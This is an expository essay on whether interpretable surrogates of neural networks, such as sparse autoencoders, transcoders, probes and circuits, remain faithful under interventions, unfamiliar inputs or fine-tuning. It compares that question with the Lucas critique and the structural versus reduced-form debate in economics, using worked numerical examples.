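# Do Interpretable Surrogates of Neural Networks Stay Faithful When the Network or Its Inputs Change?

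## What surrogates of model internals are and how their fidelity is measured

A surrogate of a neural network is a simpler model that researchers fit to some part of the network's internal states or computation and then study in the network's place. Networks are hard to understand directly because their behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that were learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks reach their outputs, therefore relies largely on surrogates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. Each of these goals involves using a surrogate under conditions different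 from those in which it was fitted. Whether it still describes the network under the new conditions depends on the kind of surrogate and on what "describes" means.

### The network

Most of these surrogates stand in for parts of a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the passage of a vector through layer $l$ in two lines, here without the token index:

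$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads. Both parts add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

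An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each position. How closely one position's query matches another's key determines how much content the head copies from the second position to the first. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The vectors computed along the way are the network's activations. They change with every input, while the weights (the numbers in the matrices) stay fixed after training.

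Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues describe the leading conjecture about why, the superposition hypothesis, under which a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions if each feature is rarely active. If so, the meaningful units are directions in activation space, and there may be far more of them than neurons.

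### The surrogates

The most direct way to simplify activations is to discard detail. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) do this to keys and queries, using vectors collected from 1,000 training sequences. To build a low-rank proxy, they find the directions along which the vectors vary most and run the network with every key and query projected onto the first $k$ directions. To build a clustered proxy, they group the vectors and replace each vector with the centre of the nearest group. Both proxies depend on the sampled sequences as well as on the network.

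A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of the input from the network's activations, for instance whether a film review is favourable. The usual linear probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. If a probe is accurate, the vector contains information about the property, but the network may not use it.

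A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites the whole vector. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The encoder turns an activation of $n$ numbers into a code of $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$ and few entries above zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form a dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its entry in the code, plus a fixed bias. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_0$, the squared error plus a penalty for every nonzero entry. Other versions penalise the size of the entries or keep only the $K$ largest. Researchers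 then label a direction by inspecting the texts on which it is active, and call such directions features or latents.

McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter model, and the largest dictionaries hold about a million directions. They trained the base models' SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. That text and the activations it produces are the fitting distribution of those SAEs, and anything else is off-distribution.

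A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so training minimises the error against $\text{MLP}(x)$ and not against $x$. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes this as a switch from modelling representation to modelling computation, one whose importance he says he underrated at the time. The attraction is considerable. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one, at the same token, is a product

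$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is how active the earlier feature is on this input, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $e_j$ is the later feature's encoder direction. The factor in brackets comes from the transcoders' weights alone. It is the same for every input, and so it promises a general statement about the network, if the transcoders can stand in for the MLPs in general.

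*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper's replacement model is the original network with every MLP output swapped for the transcoder's prediction and attention left unchanged. Errors in early layers feed into later ones, so even on ordinary text the replacement model runs partly off-distribution, with activations that the original network never produced. To study a single prompt, the paper uses a local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in and freezes the attention patterns. By construction, its output on that prompt exactly equals the network's, so the match is not evidence that the two work alike.

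A circuit is a subset of the network's own components that a researcher claims carry out a given task. Researchers usually test this claim by ablating every component outside the circuit and checking whether the network still performs the task. Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero, an average, or the output it produces on another input.

### Measures of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs or activations match the network's on a stated set of inputs and interventions. An intervention is a change that the researcher makes to the activations while the network runs. The surrogate is compared with the network even where the network is wrong. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example in which a linear surrogate closely matches a network's predictions of insurance costs but predicts the actual costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly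 to the data.

For SAEs and transcoders a standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k\rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ here is the mean activation. Many papers report its complement, explained variance. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) puts it, an explained variance of 0.8046 means that the surrogate preserves 80.46% of the variance in the activations.

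A toy SAE makes the arithmetic concrete. Let activations have two numbers, let the dictionary hold three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the bias be (1, 1). The encoder subtracts the bias, takes the product of the result with each direction, and keeps only the largest product. For the activation (4, 5.5) the subtraction leaves (3, 4.5), and the products are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. The encoder keeps 5.4, and the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4.24, 5.32). The same steps for three more activations give:

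| Activation | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5.5) | 5.4 on (0.6, 0.8) | (4.24, 5.32) | 0.09 | 10.25 |
| (3, 1) | 2 on (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 4) | 3 on (0, 1) | (1, 4) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.5 on (0, 1) | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 6.25 |

The errors sum to 1.09 and the distances to 23.5, so the FVU is 4.6% and the explained variance is 95.4%. Nearly all the error comes from the last row, where the first coordinate lies below the bias and no direction in the dictionary points that way. The unchanged SAE does much worse on four activations whose first coordinates all lie below the bias: (0, 1.5), (−2, 1.5), (0, 3.5) and (−2, 3.5). The squared errors are 1, 9, 1 and 9, and the squared distances from the new mean sum to 8, so the FVU is 2.5, which is worse than guessing the mean every time.

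FVU also weighs all directions alike, while later layers may depend heavily on a direction that carries little variance. Researchers therefore splice the reconstruction into the network: they put $\hat{x}$ where $x$ was, run the remaining layers and look at the predictions. The usual yardstick is the rise in cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the actual next token. *Aligned Training* (2026) rescales it as

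$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

with $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the untouched network, $H^*$ for the spliced one and $H_0$ for a network with those activations set to zero. Suppose the three values are 3.0, 3.2 and 10. The SAE then "recovers" 97% of the loss. The figure flatters, because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that a mediocre reconstruction looks good beside it. A small rise in cross-entropy can also stand for a large loss of ability: Sharkey and colleagues cite a 16-million-latent dictionary that, spliced into GPT-4, brought it down to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

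The same-prediction rate, a cruder measure that is easier to understand, is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network rank the same token first. Ameisen and colleagues report a rate of about 50% for their largest replacement model of a small 18-layer network. They count only tokens that the network predicts correctly and with less than 80% confidence, and including easier tokens would presumably raise the rate.

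Comprehensiveness measures how much an answer relies on individual features. The researcher ranks features by their contribution to the answer, ablates the top $k$ and records how far the answer's score falls. A large fall means that the answer relied on those features. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the top $k$ features are kept, so a lower number is better. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper on image models, computes both with a fixed linear classifier that takes the SAE's reconstruction as input. These scores describe the classifier running on the reconstruction, and a separate test is needed to show whether the original network relies on the same features.

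Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how well a proposed algorithm matches what a network computes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum at a certain place in its activations, and then adds the third. To test this, we run the network on 4 + 5 + 6, copy the activation at that place, and paste it into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

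A surrogate can do well on some of these measures and badly on others because they test different claims. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) uses sentiment as an example. One feature may predict the sentiment of a text, and another may shift the sentiment of the output when a researcher steers the network by adding the feature's direction to the activations. Neither result establishes that the network itself uses the feature to compute sentiment.

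### What the surrogate has to answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) brings these measures into one framework. (The title recalls a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate fitted for a task, and defines a task by three choices. There is a distribution $\mu$ over causal queries, a query being any well-defined question about the network, such as what it would output if someone set a certain activation to a certain value. There is a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, for example all linear probes or all circuits. And there is a discrepancy measure $D$, which scores the gap between two answers. The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the queries:

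$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with its input distribution, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to the query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's answer. Probe accuracy is the case where the queries involve no intervention, the explanations are linear maps, and the discrepancy $D$ is a classification loss. Interchange-intervention accuracy equals $1 - L_\mu$ when $\mu$ is uniform over swaps and $D$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

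"Fidelity" thus has no fixed meaning until $\mu$ is stated, as a small example from the paper shows. An input $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. One surrogate is the circuit that contains only $A$, with $B$ ablated to 0. Without interventions, it matches the network on every input, but so do the circuit that contains only $B$ and the circuit that contains both nodes. Statisticians call such a tie non-identifiability. Interventions can distinguish these circuits. If $B$ is set to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the $A$-only circuit still outputs $X$ and is wrong on half the inputs. If $A$ is set to 0, the network still outputs $X$ through $B$, but the circuit outputs 0 and is again wrong on half. If $\mu$ gives equal weight to the plain query and to the four interventions that set $A$ or $B$ to 0 or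 1, the $A$-only circuit has a risk of 0.2, and only the circuit with both nodes has a risk of zero.

Four kinds of change can put a surrogate in this position, and they enter the formula at different places. Unfamiliar inputs alter the input distribution inside $\mathfrak{C}$. Interventions on activations, such as steering and ablation, add queries to $\mu$. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the surrogate now has to answer for a network it was never fitted to. Inputs that someone has chosen to make the surrogate fail replace the average with a maximum:

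$$\max_q\, D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)$$

A surrogate with a low average error can still have a large worst-case error. It might be exact on all but one of a million inputs, and an adversary could choose that one.

### Same answers by different steps

A surrogate that matched the network's output on every possible input might still compute it differently. Mechanistic faithfulness is the stronger property that the surrogate reaches its results by the same computational steps as the network. Olah illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms. Selection sort finds the smallest item, swaps it to the front and repeats with the rest. Insertion sort goes from left to right and moves each item back to its place among those already handled. Both return the same output for every list, so by the same-prediction rate each is a perfect surrogate for the other.

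Suppose selection sort and insertion sort both start with the list 2, 3, 1. After one step, selection sort has 1, 3, 2 and insertion sort still has 2, 3, 1. If we then change the first entry in each list to 9, selection sort returns 9, 2, 3 because it never revisits the first position. Insertion sort moves the 1 to the front and returns 1, 9, 3.

Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness in much this way, by perturbing the network and its surrogate and comparing the responses. In terms of the risk formula, this is fidelity with interventions included among the queries, so in practice the difference between fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness is partly one of degree. Each further intervention rules out some rival mechanisms, but no finite number is guaranteed to rule out all of them. Another approach is to examine intermediate states. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural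 Insertion Sort* (2026) does this for a network trained to imitate insertion sort, reading out a provisional answer after every step, because a correctly sorted output does not establish that the network followed the algorithm. Olah thinks transcoders have some protection against learning a different mechanism because they replace the network one step at a time. He reasons that two sorting algorithms whose memory had to agree after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But he argues that a transcoder can still have low error on its fitting distribution while using a different mechanism within the step, and behave differently outside that distribution.

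Trained networks do diverge like this. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different integers, varying only the initial weights. The networks learned to sort such lists perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to around zero. Only the networks that need both layers can sort much longer lists. The others fail even on short lists when the numbers are consecutive, a case that random sampling almost never produces. A network of one kind, used as a surrogate for the other, would therefore agree with it almost completely on random lists of 16. Discovering the difference would require testing longer lists or consecutive numbers, or removing the second attention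 layer.

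## The Lucas critique and the dispute between structural and reduced-form models

Economists faced a version of this problem long before anyone fitted surrogates to neural networks. A government that plans to change a tax or an interest rate only has records of how people behaved under the old one, and a relation fitted to those records may fail after the change. A reduced-form model describes how quantities move together under the observed conditions, but not what produces the pattern. A structural model has parameters that its builder expects to stay fixed under a stated class of interventions. Structural models need stronger assumptions, and economists have argued for about eighty years over when those assumptions are worth making.

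### Autonomy

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, used a car to explain the difficulty. Suppose we run speed tests on a flat, dry road and record the car's top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The relation we find might be accurate enough to let us drive the car at any speed we like. But it would not explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. Such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy, because each describes some parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others.

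His formal definition starts with a class $\Omega$ of structures, wide enough that one of them would roughly describe the economy in any situation we can realistically imagine. The structures in which a relation $A$ holds form a subclass $\omega_A$. The larger $\omega_A$ is relative to $\Omega$, the more autonomous $A$ is. "Larger" can mean more important or more credible, so we can't use the definition to calculate a number until someone decides which changes in the economy to take seriously.

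A small market shows how autonomy gets lost. Suppose buyers demand $q = 10 - p$ units at price $p$, and sellers, who pay a tax $t$ on each unit, supply $q = p - t$. Solving the two equations gives $q = 5 - t/2$, which describes this market just as well as the original pair does. Haavelmo calls a relation derived this way confluent, and it can never be more autonomous than the equations behind it. If buyers become more sensitive to price and demand $q = 10 - 3p$, the supply equation still holds, but the solved relation becomes $q = 2.5 - 0.75t$.

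Researchers cannot tell how autonomous an equation is from its form or its fit. In one of Haavelmo's examples, the growth of credit is proportional to the gap between the interest rate that banks charge and a "normal" rate. If the equation comes from how savers and firms respond to interest rates, a bank can use it to predict the effect of a new rate. But if credit and the gap have merely both followed straight-line trends, an equation of the same form fits the past data equally well and fails once the bank departs from the trend. Past data can also make the economy look simpler than it is, because a factor with a large potential influence may hardly have varied. Researchers then drop it from the model and see an unexplained "break in structure" when it later moves. Haavelmo therefore calls building autonomous systems "an art" that requires factual knowledge and intuition as well as statistics.

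### What a policy question requires

Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that economists should first ask what decision the model has to inform, instead of always looking for the deepest relations available. If the tax in the market above has varied in the past, a regression of quantity on the tax finds the slope of −1/2, and a government can use it to predict sales under another tax rate without knowing the separate demand and supply curves. If the tax has always been zero, the slope can't be estimated from the data, and the government has to work it out from both curves. If the government plans to cap the price at 3, the relation between quantity and tax doesn't help. It needs the supply curve, which shows that sellers will offer only 3 units.

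Leonid Hurwicz made the related point in 1962 that "structural" has no meaning until one names the interventions. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) shows that a regression with two explanatory variables can be structural for some interventions and not for others. Suppose farmers receive seed varieties by lottery but put more fertiliser on their better land. A researcher who cannot observe soil quality regresses the harvest on seed and fertiliser. The seed coefficient can predict the effect of switching seeds, but the fertiliser coefficient partly reflects good soil, so it would be a misleading guide to the effect of spreading more fertiliser everywhere.

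### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s, economists routinely used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes such a model as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t,\, x_t,\, \theta,\, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ stands for policy and other outside forces, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is a list of coefficients fitted to past data. To evaluate a policy, an economist would feed in a different path for $x_t$, keep $\theta$ as it was and compare the results.

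Lucas objected to keeping $\theta$. The coefficients summarise decisions by households and firms about how much to save, invest and produce. Such decisions depend on what people expect to happen, and their expectations depend partly on how policy usually behaves. If the government adopts a new rule and people learn of it, they will revise their expectations and then their decisions, and the coefficients will move. He therefore replaces arbitrary paths of $x_t$ with a policy rule that has parameters $\lambda$:

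$$x_t = G(y_t,\, \lambda,\, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F\big(y_t,\, x_t,\, \theta(\lambda),\, \varepsilon_t\big)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a random disturbance to policy. A new rule changes $x_t$ directly and also changes how the rest of the economy responds to $x_t$. The standard method captured only the direct change.

His best-known application is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. Suppose that, measured as a deviation from its trend,

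$$\text{output} = 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

If inflation has averaged 2% for years and people expect 2%, a regression will give output = 0.5 × inflation − 1. A government that trusts this equation will think that raising inflation to 6% will permanently raise output by 2. The table compares the regression's prediction with what happens once people expect 6%.

| Inflation | Expected inflation | Actual output | Output predicted by the old regression |
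|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Average output is still zero, and inflation is now 6%. The two equations agree exactly in the first three rows, so no amount of data from those years could have told them apart. Vansteenberghe (2026) recounts in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* that Thomas Sargent made the general point in 1976. Two reduced forms can fit equally well under the current policy rule even if only one of them would still hold after the rule changed.

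The slope of 0.5 is not safe either. Lucas derives it from a model in which each supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. When the price rises, the supplier cannot tell whether demand for its product has gone up, which would justify producing more, or whether all prices have. The slope comes out as

$$\beta \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\beta$ is how strongly suppliers respond to a change in relative prices, $\tau^2$ is the variance of relative prices and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of surprises in the general price level. With $\beta = 1$ and equal variances, the slope is 0.5. If a more erratic policy triples $\sigma^2$, suppliers put more of each price change down to inflation, and the slope falls to 0.25.

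These errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much an investment tax credit stimulates investment, implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to regard it as temporary, so that they hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas calculates that a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect implied by the assumption of permanence. In the extreme case of a frequent but always temporary credit, the effect would be about 7 times as large.

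The models could still forecast well, and Lucas praises their record. Forecasters regularly adjusted an equation's intercept after a run of errors in the same direction. In the example above, a forecaster who kept doing this while expected inflation rose gradually from 2% to 6% would move the intercept from −1 to −3, and the forecasts would stay close to the truth throughout. The advice to aim for 6% inflation would still have been wrong. Lucas therefore concludes that short-term accuracy is no evidence about whether a model compares policies correctly.

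Lucas himself says that his approach yields better predictions only when people understand the new rule. If a government changes policy without announcing it or following a pattern, outsiders cannot foresee how people's views will shift, and he doubts that any future model could predict the result. He argues from theory and worked examples, and does not measure how far coefficients moved after any actual policy change.

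### The case for reduced forms

Many economists accepted the logic but still declined to build structural models. Christopher Sims complained in 1980 that the large models of the day relied on "incredible" restrictions, such as the assumption that some variable affects demand but not supply, which modellers imposed because they could not otherwise estimate anything. He proposed vector autoregressions, or VARs, in which every variable depends on past values of all the variables and the researcher assumes little else. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference*, credits Sims's work on money and income with reopening the question of whether causal inference requires a model and prior ideas about the direction of causation, which the Cowles Commission, the group around Marschak and Koopmans, had seemed to settle. Sims also denied that most policy decisions are changes of rule.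 A central bank that raises its interest rate by a quarter of a point has usually done so many times before, and the public already allows for such moves. In the table above, a choice between 1%, 2% and 3% inflation in a given year would be a decision of this kind, and the old regression predicts its effect correctly.

Labour economists came to distrust structural models for another reason. In 1986 Robert LaLonde studied a job-training programme whose true average effect was known because it had assigned people at random. He checked whether the usual statistical methods could recover that effect without the random assignment. The methods disagreed with one another and often missed the experimental result by a wide margin. According to Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, such failures helped to turn researchers away from formal economic models and towards experiments and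 close substitutes, such as lotteries and sudden changes in eligibility. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called this shift a "credibility revolution". Economists call this work reduced-form too, but unlike a regression on passive records, it studies an intervention that somebody actually made. A good randomised trial measures a programme's average effect with very few assumptions and no theory of why the programme worked.

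Raj Chetty's method of sufficient statistics uses reduced-form estimates to judge whether a policy is worthwhile. In the taxed market, a tax of 2 cuts sales from 5 to 4. The lost trades would have benefited buyers and sellers by a total of 1, which is half the tax times the fall in sales. The slope of −1/2 is enough to calculate this loss, so the separate supply and demand curves aren't needed. Vansteenberghe describes the approach as the modern form of Marschak's advice, valid for policy changes near those already observed.

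Critics also applied the argument to structural models. Parameters called structural are not necessarily stable, and they often depend on assumptions that the data cannot check. Vansteenberghe reports that Frank Kleibergen and Sophocles Mavroeidis estimated how sticky prices are in a standard structural Phillips curve, using methods that stay valid when the data are uninformative, and got a confidence interval with no upper limit. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that some models with forward-looking households and firms, built with the critique in mind, were less stable across changes in American monetary policy than older models without them. The usual analysis of a rule change also assumes that people treat the old rule as permanent until it ends, but if governments sometimes change their rules, people with rational expectations should already allow for that possibility.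 Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, accepts the conclusion of Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that the strategy Lucas and Sargent recommended is open to the logic of the Lucas critique.

### The structural reply

Michael Keane answered in 2010 that every estimate rests on assumptions about behaviour, and that structural economists at least write theirs down. Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston argued the same year that the price rise after one merger helps predict the effect of another only if the two markets are alike, which they rarely are. Economists therefore have to judge which differences matter and by how much, and they can make those judgments explicit in a model of demand and pricing.

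Experiments have the same difficulty with designs that nobody has tried. Most trials test a single version of a programme because trials are expensive. Todd and Wolpin give the example of the Mexican trial of PROGRESA, which paid poor families who met certain conditions. The trial measured the effect of the payments on offer, so a government that wants to know the effect of doubling them, or of imposing untried conditions, must extrapolate. A structural model can do this, but Todd and Wolpin concede that it normally relies on assumptions about functional forms and error distributions that are chosen for computational convenience and not derived from economics.

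Structural modelers answer the charge that their parameters are merely assumed by testing the model on an intervention that was not used to fit it. David Wise did this in 1985 with an experiment that gave some families a rent subsidy. He fitted a model of housing demand only to the families without the subsidy, used it to forecast the subsidy's effect, and compared the forecast with the measured effect. Because a lottery had divided the families, a bad forecast had to come from the model rather than from differences between the groups. Todd and Wolpin know of no one who repeated this kind of test until their own work on PROGRESA about two decades later. Less strict comparisons from the 1970s gave mixed results. Trials of a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings, found that working hours respond to taxes somewhat less than non-experimental estimates had suggested.

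I think this is the best reply the structural side has, because it makes invariance something a model can fail to show.

A success is still limited evidence, because parameters that stayed stable under one subsidy might change under a rent freeze.

### Whether the critique matters in practice

Governments have changed their policies many times, so economists can check whether fitted coefficients changed at those times. They usually do this by testing for super-exogeneity, a concept that Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced in 1983. A policy variable is super-exogenous for an equation if the equation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates the variable changes. To test this, a researcher finds the dates when policy behaved differently, for instance when average inflation shifted, and looks for breaks in the equation at those dates. Engle, Hendry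 and Richard noted that data can refute invariance to past changes, but that invariance to all changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted".

Many equations passed the tests, and economists disagreed about why. In 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which the critique holds by construction and found that the tests usually failed to detect it in samples as short as those economists have. Glenn Rudebusch concluded in 2005 that the critique had only "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy. He thought weak tests were unlikely to explain the absence of breaks, and argued that past shifts in American policy were too small to change the coefficients much, even if people do look ahead.

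The inflation example suggests how far the two findings are compatible. Suppose output also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1, and we have 20 years of data on each side of a policy change. If average inflation goes from 2% to 2.5%, the intercept moves by 0.25, while the standard error of the estimated change is about 0.32. A test at the 5% level would detect the break about one time in eight. If average inflation goes from 2% to 6%, the intercept moves by 2, and the test would almost always detect it. The break caused by a small shift is hard to detect and also does little damage, so passing many tests after small shifts is weak evidence that the model will hold after a large one.

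One coefficient that did move is the slope of the measured Phillips curve, which has flattened in recent decades. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that better monetary policy is the reason. If a central bank held inflation at exactly 2% whatever happened to output, a regression of inflation on output would find a slope of zero, even if firms set prices exactly as before. Vansteenberghe treats this as an example of the Lucas critique, but it looks closer to Haavelmo's confluent relations, since the coefficient can change with the policy rule without any change in how people behave or what they expect.

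### When a reduced form is enough

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed in 2003 that reduced-form predictions are safe for modest interventions, which are too ordinary to make people suspect a new rule. To judge whether a planned intervention is modest, one can compare it with the surprises that policy normally produces. Suppose a central bank's quarterly surprises are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. One surprise of that size is unremarkable, but eight in a row in the same direction add up to 2 points. The sum of eight ordinary surprises has a standard deviation of only 0.71 points, so a total at least 2 points from zero would occur by chance about once in 200 times. People would reasonably conclude that the bank had changed its policy. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, likewise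 finds the assumption most strained when the required surprises are large, persistent and one-sided.

Real policy questions often fail this test. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) use a VAR fitted to earlier data to calculate the best path for the American interest rate over eight quarters from the start of 2006. To follow that path by surprise, the Federal Reserve would have had to deliver large surprises several quarters in a row. Kitagawa and Martinalli acknowledge that this makes it less credible that the public would be surprised every time.

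Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in 2023 how to evaluate even a lasting change of policy rule without a full structural model. They assume that the economy is approximately linear and that policy affects households and firms only through the interest rate path they expect. People then react to an expected path in the same way whether it comes from a new rule or from a series of announcements under the old one. A researcher who has measured the effects of enough different announcements can therefore combine them to imitate the new rule.

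Suppose that, under the existing rule, an oil shock raises both inflation and the interest rate, and we want to know what would have happened with the rate held steady. We have measured the effects of two announcements, one of a higher rate this year and one of a higher rate next year:

| | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock, existing rule | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
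| Announcement A | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Announcement B | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Oil shock, steady rate | 0 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.0 |

The last row is the first row minus A and minus half of B. People are never fooled, because they learn the whole path of the rate at the start.

The method needs a separate measured announcement for each stretch of the path it has to control. With announcement A alone, we could cancel this year's rise in the rate but not next year's. Economists have found few such announcements. Kitagawa and Martinalli use three for their eight-quarter path, so they fix the expected rate only at certain dates. In 2024, Tomás Caravello, McKay and Wolf proposed filling such gaps with structural models fitted to the announcements that economists can measure. This brings back some of the assumptions the method was meant to avoid.

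The measured effects are also only estimates. Kitagawa and Martinalli show that treating them as exact, which is the normal practice, leads to worse decisions than allowing for the uncertainty. In simulations based on American data, a rule that allowed for it had a lower expected loss than the standard rule in at least 95% of the cases they drew. The standard rule's median regret, or how much worse it did than the best possible choice, was almost eight times as high as the other rule's for surprise policies and three times as high for announced ones.

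Wang proves that, within this linear setting, a structural model, a VAR and a set of simple regressions all predict the same effect of a policy path if they imply the same responses to shocks. The remaining disagreement is about whether households and firms, given the path they expect, behave the same way whatever the policy rule. In Lucas's model they do not, because suppliers respond less to a price rise when policy has made the general price level more erratic. Two rules that lead people to expect the same average path can therefore still produce different behaviour.

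## Which parts of the economic argument apply to neural networks

A surrogate fitted to a network's ordinary behaviour is in much the same position as an equation fitted to an economy under one policy. Economists use the name deep parameters for the quantities they expect to survive a change of policy, such as people's tastes and the available technology. With that addition, the terms line up like this:

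| Economics | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Policy regime | Fitting distribution |
| Reduced-form model | Surrogate |
| Deep parameters | Weights |
| Change of policy | Intervention, unfamiliar inputs or fine-tuning |

Economists who apply the Lucas critique to machine learning usually treat the network as the reduced-form model and the economy as the thing it describes. *Predictive economics* (2025), for instance, warns that predictive models that ignore structural relationships may fail when the regime changes, particularly if people adapt strategically. In interpretability, the surrogate is the model and the network is the thing it describes, so the critique applies only to the extent that networks change in the way economies do.

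Suppose a very small network stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, among its activations and outputs $y = 3a - b$. On ordinary inputs, $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so the surrogates $y = 2a$ and $y = 2b$ both fit perfectly.

| Situation | $a$ | $b$ | Network | $y = 2a$ | $y = 2b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same input, $b$ ablated to 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Same input, 1 added to $a$ | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
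| Unfamiliar input with $b = -a$ | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
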